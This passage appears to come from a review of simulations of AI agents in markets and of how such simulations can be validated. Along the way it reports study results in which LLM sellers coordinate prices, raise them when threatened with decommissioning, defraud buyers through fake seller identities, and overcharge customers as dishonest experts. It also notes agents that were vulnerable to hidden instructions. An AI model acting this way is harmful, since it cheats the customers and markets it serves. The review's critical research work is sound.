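None of the models converged as well as people did. GPT-5.4 mini came closest, but its prices in the last round were about as dispersed as the human traders' prices in their first round. The average price is a poor test. With GPT-5.4, it was exactly $2.00 in the first round, but the traders made so few trades that they missed more than half of the possible gains.

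The immediate cause was haggling. Most traders improved on the best offer by only one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 traders usually did not accept a price until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Closing a one-dollar gap this way takes about 100 offers, a third of the turns in a round. Gemini traders accepted when the gap was about 50 cents. The instructions mention a cap on orders but don't give its size, so the traders may not have taken the shortage of time into account. Struski and colleagues concede that more turns could have produced more trades, but argue that a slow market is itself less efficient.

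The researchers also say that LLM markets are less efficient than human ones, but they give no efficiency figure for Smith's traders, so their direct evidence is about prices. The human figures come from a single session, although decades of later experiments found similar convergence. The smallest model's success does not yet show that size matters, because the researchers did not design the experiment to test the effect of size.

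### What a random-trader baseline would add

Struski and colleagues compare their agents with people and with theory, but not with random traders. If random traders with a budget limit achieved 95% efficiency in the same program with the same 300 turns, GPT-5.4's haggling would be hurting efficiency, since traders that don't think at all would do better. If random traders achieved only 60%, the turn limit or another rule of the program would probably be the cause. The published results aren't enough to tell which is the case, even though running the random traders would require no language model and cost almost nothing.

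Market rules clearly affect language-model agents. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four buyers and four sellers the same private values and costs under five different trading rules. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers take or leave them, and in a posted-bid market the roles are reversed. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs traders at random and each names a price once. The table shows efficiency in per cent:

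| Trading rule | Average of four models | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Double auction | 71.5 | 89.1 | 35.2 |
| Posted offer | 66.5 | 74.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bid | 66.2 | 85.8 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 57.1 | 81.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash looked like an excellent trader in the call market but a hopeless one in the double auction, so testing it in only one of them would have misled a researcher. Results can also differ between two markets that are both called double auctions. GPT-5 did well in Chupilkin's, while the newer GPT-5.4 did badly in the one run by Struski and colleagues. This is probably partly because Chupilkin gave each trader only one turn per round, which makes haggling by the cent impossible, though the traders' values and the prompts also differed.

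Some researchers check their results with simpler agents. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market where a minority of agents spread harmful information. It defined collapse by its own thresholds for the spread of information and for market stress. The minority needed to cause a collapse half the time fell from 4.7% of agents in a society of 100 to 2.2% in a society of 2,000. The same trend appeared with five other language models, and when programmed rules made the decisions. This makes the trend less likely to be a quirk of one model, and suggests that it comes from how agents influence each other, not from how language models reason.

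### When high prices look like collusion

Researchers often detect collusion by comparing prices with the competitive level. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents based on GPT-4 could set prices above that level without being told to collude. Struski and colleagues point out that the comparison works only if agents that aren't colluding would reach the competitive price, and their non-colluding agents did not.

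GPT-5.4 mini's average price in the first round, for example, was 17% above equilibrium, although the sellers couldn't send each other messages. The likely cause is that buyers conceded faster than sellers, which pushes prices up without any agreement among the sellers. Over 90% of the sellers' improvements were one-cent cuts, while nearly 40% of the buyers' improvements were increases of more than 25 cents.

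*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) treats the same one-cent cuts as possible signs of collusion. In its simulated market, five sellers value one lot of metal at $80 and five buyers value it at $100. They trade for 30 rounds, with GPT-4.1 making the decisions in the main version. Sellers who could message each other asked for higher prices and planned together more, according to a second language model that scored their written reasoning for planning. Without messages, asking prices were not above the researchers' competitive benchmark after the tenth round.

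That benchmark is $90, the midpoint between the two values. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 is an equilibrium, because everyone can trade at it. A price of $92 is therefore within the competitive range. The relevant measure is the difference between conditions, which is modest for trade prices. The average was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the confidence intervals overlap.

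If the sellers were running a cartel, it did not raise their total profit, which was about $451 with messages and $613 without. These averages imply roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. As with GPT-5.4 in Smith's market, the sellers held out for better prices and often sold nothing.

Prices rose much further, to $96.26, when the sellers received a message from their "CEO" threatening to decommission them if they did not keep healthy margins. The message also said that management tracked the average price of their completed trades. Even a seller that ignored its rivals would then have good reason to ask for more, so the higher price is not itself evidence of collusion.

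The evidence shows only that GPT-4.1 sellers try to coordinate more when they can talk. To show that they succeed, researchers need to know what the same agents charge when coordination is impossible, for instance when each faces programmed rivals that can't respond to signals. They could also make one seller cut its price and see whether the others punish it. Random traders are still useful for showing what prices the market's rules produce when nobody has a strategy, but they can't replace a baseline of language-model sellers acting alone.

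### The advantage of answering first

Agents can also weaken competition from the buyers' side. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a market where some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wants crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating, for example, their agent searches for restaurants, questions some of them, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

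Bansal and colleagues compared AI agents with simple baselines, including one that picks at random among the businesses that sell the right items and one that picks the cheapest of those without checking for features such as outdoor seating. The better commercial models beat both, even with a realistic search tool. When the search returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents seem to improve on the simple rules because they ask businesses questions that uncover information the rules lack.

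The agents made worse purchases when they had more options. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, the least affected model. It fell by 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned.

The most widely cited result is that agents chose the first of three offers between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering quickly. The advantage was smallest, at 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Random choice would select each offer a third of the time. A one-line program that accepts the first suitable offer would choose the first every time,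 as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some conditions.

Taking the first offer is harmful only if a later one would have been better. If the offers are equally good, taking the first saves time. A stronger test would make the first offer worse by a known amount and measure how much worse it must be before the agent waits. The losses from longer search results suggest that early acceptance sometimes hurts customers, but Bansal and colleagues present that link as a hypothesis.

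They also warn that businesses might start competing on speed instead of quality. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it, because nobody in the market learned from earlier rounds. Customers might equally add one line to their agents' instructions telling them to wait for three offers.

### Price wars and false identities

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, report almost the reverse of collusion. In The Crash, the first of their two markets, five firms sell the same good for 365 simulated days. Each firm pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrive each day, compare the prices of a few firms and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

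When customers compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt (87%), as did 10 of the 15 run by GPT-5.4 (67%) and none of the 15 run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Karten and colleagues attribute the bankruptcies to firms undercutting each other until they sold below cost. Each model's results come from only three runs with five firms each. The gap between Claude and Gemini is too large to be chance, but smaller differences in the study mean little.

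The researchers instructed some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. They say these "stabilizing" firms reduced bankruptcies for every model. But when customers compared three firms, GPT-5.4's bankruptcy rate was 67% with no stabilizing firms and above 80% with three. The instruction may have backfired, or the difference, which amounts to two or three firms, may be due to chance.

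The market's rules also cause more of the failures than the name "price war" suggests. If five firms share 30 customers equally, each sells six units a day and must charge at least $1.33 to cover its overheads. A firm that charges $1.20 is still heading for bankruptcy, even though its price is above the cost of the good. The profit formula also includes a 5% tax on a firm's cash. If the tax applies every day, as the formula implies, a firm that starts with $500 and sells nothing lasts 51 days, compared with about 250 without the tax.

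When customers compare all five firms, the cheapest firm wins every customer as long as it has stock, so its four rivals could go bankrupt even if nobody ever prices below cost. In the experiment, more than 65% of firms failed under this condition, even when all five had instructions to hold their prices. Textbook economics predicts fierce competition when customers can see every price, although Karten and colleagues call it counterintuitive that better-informed customers make the market less stable. Running the same market with five simple programs that each charge a fixed margin would show how many firms fail without any strategic behaviour.

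The second market simulates fraud. Twelve sellers list used cars for twelve buyers, but one deceiver controls up to nine of the sellers, a tactic known as a Sybil attack. The deceiver's cars are all in poor condition, but it advertises them as better. When an identity's reputation falls too low, the deceiver replaces it with a new one that starts with a good reputation.

When nine of the twelve sellers were false, the deceiver took between 10% and 17% of revenue, depending on which model ran the buyers. Buyers who picked listings at random would have made about three-quarters of their purchases from the deceiver. So the buyers resisted most of the fraud, although revenue may understate the number of victims if the bad cars were cheap. Bids also fell from about ten per step with three false sellers to six with nine, because buyers became reluctant to buy.

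The researchers assigned the fraud to the deceiver, so this market tests how buyers respond to fraud but not whether sellers would choose to commit it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) gave sellers that choice. Its sellers are experts, all run by GPT-5.1, that diagnose a customer's problem and can charge for an expensive treatment after providing a cheap one, as a dishonest mechanic might. Without special instructions, the experts cheated when the rules allowed it and kept cheating over 16 rounds. Theory predicts that any self-interested expert would cheat in that market, so the result isn't a sign of unusual malice. When the experts were instructed to value everyone's total earnings, cheating almost disappeared in single-round markets.

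### A simulated town in Nepal

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, built something much closer to a whole economy. They put 100 agents in a copy of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 places and 3,981 items on sale. The agents work shifts, buy food and talk to each other, and some own businesses. The study analyses 91 runs with 2.44 million decisions. The language models processed 21.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text).

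The main experiment compares runs with few tourists to runs with twelve times as many. Businesses earned 4.62 times as much in the runs with more tourists. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about 3.07 times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which is indistinguishable from no change, so they fell from 90% of business revenue to 20%. Owners changed about 0.3% of prices.

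This resembles the worry that people could lose their share of an economy's income even as it grows, but the design makes it weak evidence that the agents decided to keep the money. Every item starts with a default price, and an owner has to take a specific action to change it. The agents took that action about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' reluctance from the stickiness built into the simulation, and that they did not try reminding owners that they could raise wages. A program in which owners never change a price or a wage would give much the same result.

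The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of the money 13 days later. The researchers contrast this with people, who typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. However, a well-known estimate for people covers a longer period, the three months after a tax rebate. The simulated agents may also have had little to buy, since food is the only purchase the study names.

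The study is unusually careful in some ways. Two separate programs check each run, and one confirms that every agent's change in wealth equals the sum of its transactions. But the wealth of the town's places was about 5.1 million rupees higher in the runs with many tourists, which is hard to reconcile with tourists spending only about 1 million more. Regmi and colleagues may define this wealth in a way that explains the gap, but they don't say so.

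They also measured how far agents kept their place in the ranking from richest to poorest. A correlation of 1 means that the order did not change at all:

| Length of run | Number of runs | Correlation between first and last ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 |

Regmi and colleagues argue that a short study would wrongly conclude that the distribution of wealth was frozen. They are right that the length of a run matters, since every 12-week run showed more movement than every two-week run. But a simple calculation would have warned against that conclusion. If the ranking changed at a steady rate, 0.964 after two weeks would become about 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26. Surprisingly, the ranking changed more slowly than that. Only one run lasted 26 weeks, so nobody can tell whether others would end in the same place, and they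 might not if the process is not ergodic.

The clearest result came from replacing the language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b. Median wealth fell by 22.9%, and the number of agents who moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution rose by 62.4%. For each of the eight outcomes compared, all nine pairs of runs differed in the same direction, which gives the smallest p-value possible with nine pairs. Some of the difference may be technical, since gpt-oss needed different settings and made more errors when using its tools. Still, results from either model alone would not support a general claim about "AI agents".

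By contrast, removing the agents' memory made no detectable difference to economic outcomes, but six pairs of runs are too few to show that memory is unimportant. A control test that changed only the layout of the town is less reassuring than Regmi and colleagues suggest, because two of the eight outcomes, the number of actions and the failure rate of economic actions, differed at the 5% level.

All three researchers work for the company Karela Technologies. They disclose that they planned 30 runs for each condition and completed nine. They have released the data but not the simulation platform, so outsiders can recheck the statistics but can't test what would happen if the default prices were less sticky.

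### Collusion or destructive undercutting?

These studies don't agree on what language-model sellers do to prices:

| Study | Sellers | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|
| Struski and colleagues | 11 | Above equilibrium with GPT-5.4 mini, usually below it with GPT-5.4 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 5 | Higher when sellers could talk, and much higher under pressure from a "CEO" |
| Chupilkin | 4 | Low when sellers posted the prices, high when buyers did |
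| Karten and colleagues | 5 | Price wars with two models, stable prices with the third |
| Erlei and Meub | 4 | Lower than in the same markets with people |
| Regmi and colleagues | 762 places | Almost no changes |

Part of the disagreement is about when researchers look at the market. In The Crash, the surviving Gemini and GPT-5.4 firms ended up charging about three and a half times the cost of the good after most of their competitors had gone bankrupt. Someone who saw only the final prices might suspect collusion instead.

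The same behaviour can also be called either stability or a lack of competition. The Claude firms in The Crash all survived, with steady prices averaging $1.94, and Karten and colleagues treat this as a healthy market. But if the firms shared customers equally, they could have covered their costs at $1.33, so a regulator might ask why five competitors all charged so much more. The researchers also trained a small model to keep the market stable, and its prices settled near $2.00. An instruction to ignore a rival's price cut may prevent bankruptcies, but it is also an instruction not to compete.

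The markets differ in ways that should affect whether agents collude. Economists expect two sellers to collude more easily than five, and fixed costs make a price war more dangerous. Karten and colleagues contrast their results with those of Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which competing AI agents formed price cartels. Even the layout of a prompt can change how much agents cooperate, so comparing studies won't settle why their results differ. A better experiment would put the same models in one market and vary the number of sellers, their fixed costs and whether they can talk to each other.

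The studies show more consistently that the choice of model matters, but they differ on which kind is best. The smallest model traded most efficiently in Smith's market. In Magentic Marketplace, two small open-weight models were among the most vulnerable to fake awards and hidden instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely resistant.

The agents' patience also differed between markets. In Magentic Marketplace, agents accepted the first offer and ignored the rest. In Smith's market, GPT-5.4 agents haggled over single cents until the round ended without a trade. The two markets used different models, but they also gave the agents different choices. A shopper in Magentic Marketplace could finish by paying, while a trader in Smith's market could always try to gain one more cent. A researcher who ran only one of these markets could easily have mistaken the effect of its rules for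 a general trait of AI agents.

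## What a simulation can support without full validation

None of these market experiments has a forecasting record, and a simulation of an irreversible loss of human influence may never get one. Modellers have long argued that models have purposes other than prediction, so such simulations may still be useful.

### Reasons to build a model that can't predict

Epstein's *Why Model?* (2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. The first is explanation. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes but can't predict when or where the next one will strike.

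His strongest argument is that people who reject explicit models are using a model anyway. Someone who says that competition will stop AI sellers from overcharging has a model of how sellers behave, but nobody else can inspect it. To turn it into a program, that person would have to decide whether sellers see each other's prices and how quickly they react. Other people could then dispute those assumptions, change them and rerun the program.

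Epstein also argues that a theory often comes before the data and guides what researchers collect, rather than only summarising data they already have. This matters for AI economies, which have produced little data so far. If a simulated market is stable when agents take turns but crashes when they all act at once, researchers have a reason to start recording the timing of real agents' decisions.

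Simulations are particularly valuable in AI safety for finding conditions under which a safeguard fails. One realistic failure is enough to refute the claim that the safeguard always works, which no number of successes can prove. If a safeguard holds in 300 independent runs, researchers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such runs, but they learn nothing about conditions they didn't try.

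Different purposes need different tests. Edmonds (2019), in *The Pitfalls of ABM depending on your model purpose*, asks modellers to consider what could go wrong with a model used for a given purpose, test for it, and report how far they have ruled it out. He covers five purposes, which roughly require the following:

| Purpose | What the modeller claims | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model can anticipate unknown facts | Repeated forecasts of data that played no part in building it |
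| Explanation | This process could have produced a known pattern | The output matches the pattern, and separate evidence supports the process |
| Theoretical exploration | These rules generally lead to this result | The result holds across a wide range of settings and isn't due to a bug |
| Illustration | One case makes an idea clear | The program does what the modeller describes, and nobody presents the case as typical |
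| Analogy | This is a useful way to think about a problem | It suggests ideas that researchers can test by other means |

Passing one of these tests doesn't justify using the model for another purpose. Schelling's coins are enough to illustrate how mild preferences can lead to segregation. To claim that mild preferences generally do, a modeller has to vary the preferences, the grid and the rules for moving. To explain segregation in Buffalo, the modeller also needs evidence about the households there.

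### Cheap possibility results

Modellers who can't defend a forecast often claim only that an outcome is possible. Like a good fit to data, that claim is less informative if the simulation could easily have produced something else.

Suppose half of all market designs are prone to crashes. A researcher who keeps adjusting a flexible simulation until it crashes might get a crash for 95% of the crash-prone designs and 90% of the safe ones. A simulated crash then raises the probability that a design is crash-prone from 50% to only 51%. With settings fixed in advance, the simulation might crash for 60% of the crash-prone designs and 10% of the safe ones. A crash then raises the probability to 86%.

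A possibility result is also more informative when its assumptions are mild. Schelling's result surprised people because his agents didn't want segregation. If a researcher tells simulated sellers to collude and they do, the result shows only that they can follow the instruction.

Epstein wrote that for most of the social sciences, having several competing sets of rules that generate the same pattern would be "an embarrassment of riches", since the immediate task was to find any that worked. Language models have made it much easier to produce a plausible simulated society, so researchers now need evidence that distinguishes between explanations more than they did before. Epstein suggested getting such evidence from experiments on individuals, which are easy to run when the individuals are AI agents.

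People can treat even a careful exploratory result as a forecast when they repeat it. In 1972 Donella Meadows and colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, based on a computer model of population, industry and natural resources. They wrote that its graphs were not exact predictions, but people have been checking them against real figures ever since. People could easily misread Zhang and colleagues' finding in the same way. In their simulated society, harmful agents making up 2.2% of the population caused a collapse half the time. That figure depends on the researchers' own definition of collapse, which people are likely to leave out when they quote the number.

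A disclaimer doesn't solve this problem if the same study recommends a policy. Anyone who prefers one safeguard to another because of a simulation is predicting that it will work better in reality.

### Testing a policy across many models

Exploratory modelling, which Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation described in 1993, is an attempt to choose a policy without relying on a single forecast. An analyst builds many models rather than looking for the best one. The models are all consistent with what is known but make different assumptions about what isn't. The analyst runs each policy in every model and judges it by how widely it gives acceptable results. Where a policy fails, the analyst works out which assumption is responsible.

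Suppose a regulator is considering two safeguards for a marketplace where AI agents buy supplies for businesses. An automatic shut-off would suspend any agent whose purchases look abnormal, and a spending cap would limit how much each agent can spend in a day.

Nobody knows how faults will arise, so the analyst builds three models. In the first, agents go wrong independently. In the second, faults spread from one agent to another. In the third, most agents run on the same language model and go wrong together, so the shut-off suspends nearly all of them and businesses run out of supplies. The table shows the benefit of each safeguard compared with doing nothing, in millions of dollars a year:

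| | Independent faults | Spreading faults | Shared faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shut-off | 100 | 80 | −60 | 40 |
| Spending cap | 30 | 35 | 25 | 30 |

The shut-off does better on average but causes a large loss when faults are shared. The cap helps in all three models, so a regulator who wants above all to avoid making things worse would choose it. Analysts also often compare regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available in the same model. The shut-off's largest regret is 85 and the cap's is 70, so the cap is also better on this measure.

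If the first two models are equally likely, the shut-off has a higher expected benefit than the cap as long as the chance of shared faults is below about 40%. The regulator can therefore concentrate on finding out how many agents use the same language model. The analyst could also limit the shut-off to suspending at most a tenth of the agents at once, then rerun all three models.

The results still depend on which models the analyst includes. Adding two near-copies of the first model would raise the shut-off's average from 40 to 64 and leave the cap's at 30, without adding any evidence about real faults. The worst case is just as easy to manipulate, because a single absurd model can rule out any policy. The analyst should therefore decide in advance what makes a model plausible enough to include. A policy that passes in every model can still fail in reality if all the models leave out the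 same danger.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts moved towards agreement that the field will need more than one model. The paper points out that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order, which may matter more for a decision. Disagreement between models is also useful when it identifies an important assumption, as with the third model in the marketplace example. Weather forecasters can also weight their models by the models' past accuracy, but there is no such record for an unprecedented catastrophe.

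### Rules that are enough to produce a danger

To build plausible models of AI agents, researchers need to know how agents cause harm together. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from a collective danger, such as collusion, and looking for interaction rules sufficient to produce it. These rules determine who can message whom, what agents see of each other's behaviour, whether they act in turn, what they remember and which tools they have. Researchers would vary the rules to see which matter, test safeguards in the same environment, and finally compare the results with data from deployed agents.

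The proposal is attractive because people design these rules, so a platform can hide visible popularity counts if they cause trouble among AI agents. Pierucci and colleagues also cite work suggesting that telling agents not to collude may fail when they benefit from colluding, while outside enforcement can reduce collusion. A simulation can compare two such safeguards even if it can't predict how much collusion will occur.

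However, a sufficient cause may not be the only one. Even if private messages are enough to produce collusion, sellers may also be able to coordinate without them by watching each other's prices. To show that a ban on messages works, researchers have to look for other ways sellers could collude under the ban.

Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for a good account of a danger. The rules must generate the danger, the account must identify the process without assuming the outcome, and evidence from real systems must support that process. The last two conditions are much harder to meet than the first, as their example shows.

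In that example, language-model agents browsed a feed of 48 news items, shuffled before each visit, and chose which to endorse. The researchers either hid the number of earlier endorsements, let it build up naturally, or set it artificially. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions and almost never chose items near the bottom, however popular. They were more likely to choose an item near the top if it had a visible endorsement, but additional endorsements had no consistent effect.

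The researchers present this as a mechanism of herding, which they define as agents converging on the same items or choices because of what other agents do. But if the feed has a new random order on every visit, a preference for the top spreads endorsements across the whole feed. If agents chose only from the first four positions, each item would appear there on one visit in twelve. Agents would converge on the same items only if many of them saw those items at the top, which could happen on a real platform or if an attacker controlled the ranking. That danger is plausible, but shuffling the feed doesn't produce it. The researchers don't report testing a safeguard or comparing their results with a real feed.

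Small experiments like this at least make such problems easy to spot. Lee and colleagues warn that causes become harder to identify as a simulated society grows more complex.

### Matching the checks to the claim

Ye and colleagues, whose experiments showed how much the layout of a prompt can matter, argue that researchers need stricter checks for stronger claims. They distinguish three levels, illustrated here with echo chambers:

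| Level | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory probe | Agents might form echo chambers | The result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or language model |
| Mechanism claim | Echo chambers form because agents start out connected to like-minded agents | It also survives changes to the agents' descriptions, memory, interaction rules, environment and measurements |
| Policy claim | Changing the feed would weaken echo chambers | The most demanding audit, because readers may take the simulated effect for a reliable prediction |

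They also ask for more evidence when a simulation is open-ended or the stakes are high. Researchers should try several reasonable alternatives for each choice they vary, and test several families of language models before making claims about language-model agents in general.

In this procedure, researchers state the claim, then record which changes they will make and what would count as the claim still holding. They classify the result as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. In the echo-chamber experiment, for example, agents mostly interacted with their own side on only some of the starting networks, so a claim that they generally do so would be limited in scope. If the claim also failed when someone reformatted the agents' profiles, it would be sensitive to implementation.

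Ye and colleagues see robustness as a sign that a finding is stable enough to be worth comparing with reality, not as a replacement for that comparison.

Some critics think simulations built on language models should be used only to generate hypotheses. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, accept this limit for their own simulation but still check it thoroughly. They simulate the market for AI models over 40 months, with six developers, a regulator, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers. Language models make the decisions for the developers, regulator and investors.

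The simulation tests whether keeping benchmarks secret brings published scores closer to what customers experience. In the main runs with language models, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three.

The gap can widen because, in this simulation, a secret test gives slightly different weights to the skills it measures. Suppose a developer's model scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.6 on medical knowledge. Moving a tenth of a medical benchmark's total weight from knowledge to reasoning raises the model's score by 0.02 but doesn't make the model more useful to doctors. If the score was already too high, the change adds to the error.

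Dave and colleagues first state what they expect the simulation to get right, which is the direction of each effect and the ranking of the different levels of secrecy. They don't claim that it gets the sizes right. They then carry out several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the language models with simple rules | The effect has the same direction on 12 of 13 benchmarks |
| Keep the tests secret but leave the weights unchanged | The three gaps that had widened in every run now widen in 50% to 70% of runs |
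| Use two other language models, with three runs per condition | The ranking of the levels of secrecy is the same |
| Apply both sets of weights to the developers' final skills | This reproduces the direction of the effect on all 13 benchmarks |
| Add a test of specialist knowledge at the start | In runs with simple rules, two of the three gaps never widen |

The test with unchanged weights is especially informative because it could have shown that secrecy alone was responsible. The agreement between language models and simple rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions use the same scoring formula, which accounts for most of the effect in the runs where Dave and colleagues measured its contribution.

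Although the formula explains so much, Dave and colleagues argue that the simulation is still needed. When they apply the formula to the developers' initial skills, it gives the wrong direction on three benchmarks. It works only after the developers have spent the run improving the skills that benchmarks reward.

The checks did not test whether real secret benchmarks shift the weights in this way, so they support only a claim about how the simulation works. The result is still a hypothesis about the real market, which someone could test by comparing the public and secret versions of actual benchmarks.

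### When the disaster hasn't happened

The workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe dealt mainly with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and left out job losses. But its participants faced the same problem as people who simulate AI economies, which is that nobody can check the models against disasters that haven't happened. They did not resolve which validation standards would be both achievable and strong enough to justify using the models.

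The participants suggested some partial measures. Researchers can check how much an estimate changes when a parameter does, since an error matters less in a parameter that barely affects the estimate. They can also test one part of a model, for example with a trial that measures how much an AI system helps novice hackers. And they can record the evidence for each assumption and review it when, say, a more capable AI model comes out. The participants generally wanted new evidence to trigger updates, but did not agree on how often models should be updated.

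Testing the parts of a simulation separately doesn't show how they combine. Suppose an attack has five steps, and trials show that half of all novices can complete each one. If success at each step is independent of success at the others, about 3% of novices can complete the attack. If the same people succeed at every step, 50% can. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume the steps are independent, even though an AI system that is good at one step is likely to be good at others.

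Estimating such numbers requires experts who understand both AI and the relevant field, and few people do. Some participants were interested in asking language models instead. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose risks they are meant to measure.

### What a study should disclose

Without an agreed standard of validation, readers have to judge each simulation for themselves, which they can do only if the researchers disclose enough. A study should state its purpose before presenting its results, because the purpose determines which test applies. Edmonds usefully advises researchers to report how far they have ruled out each threat.

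Researchers should also list the choices they were free to make, including prompts, language models, parameters and market rules, and say which alternatives they tested and which they did not. Dave and colleagues label each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored to outside evidence or stipulated. The labels let readers see which results depend on the researchers' judgement.

Baseline results should appear next to the main result. If random traders or fixed rules produce the same pattern, readers should learn this before reading an explanation based on the agents' reasoning.

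Researchers should report how many runs they planned, how many they completed, and what happened in the rest. It is just as important to report repeats that contradict the main result. In one of Dave and colleagues' runs, four of five developers increased the share of their budget spent on research after a rival's breakthrough. In three further runs, the share rose in some cases and fell in others, so the researchers drew no conclusion. If they had reported only the first run, they would have presented a clear but unreliable finding.

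Individual replies can fail as well. In the same simulation, a developer whose language model gives three unusable replies in a row keeps its previous budget. A reader who didn't know this could mistake a technical fault for a cautious decision.

Researchers need to justify how long they ran a simulation and say whether the results were still changing when it ended. A short run of The Crash, for example, would have shown the price war but not the high prices that followed.

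Finally, researchers should state, next to their main finding, which tempting conclusion their study does not support. Dave and colleagues write that their simulation "predicts no real market". A more specific statement is even better. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could say that 2.2% is not an estimate of how many harmful agents it would take to crash a real market.
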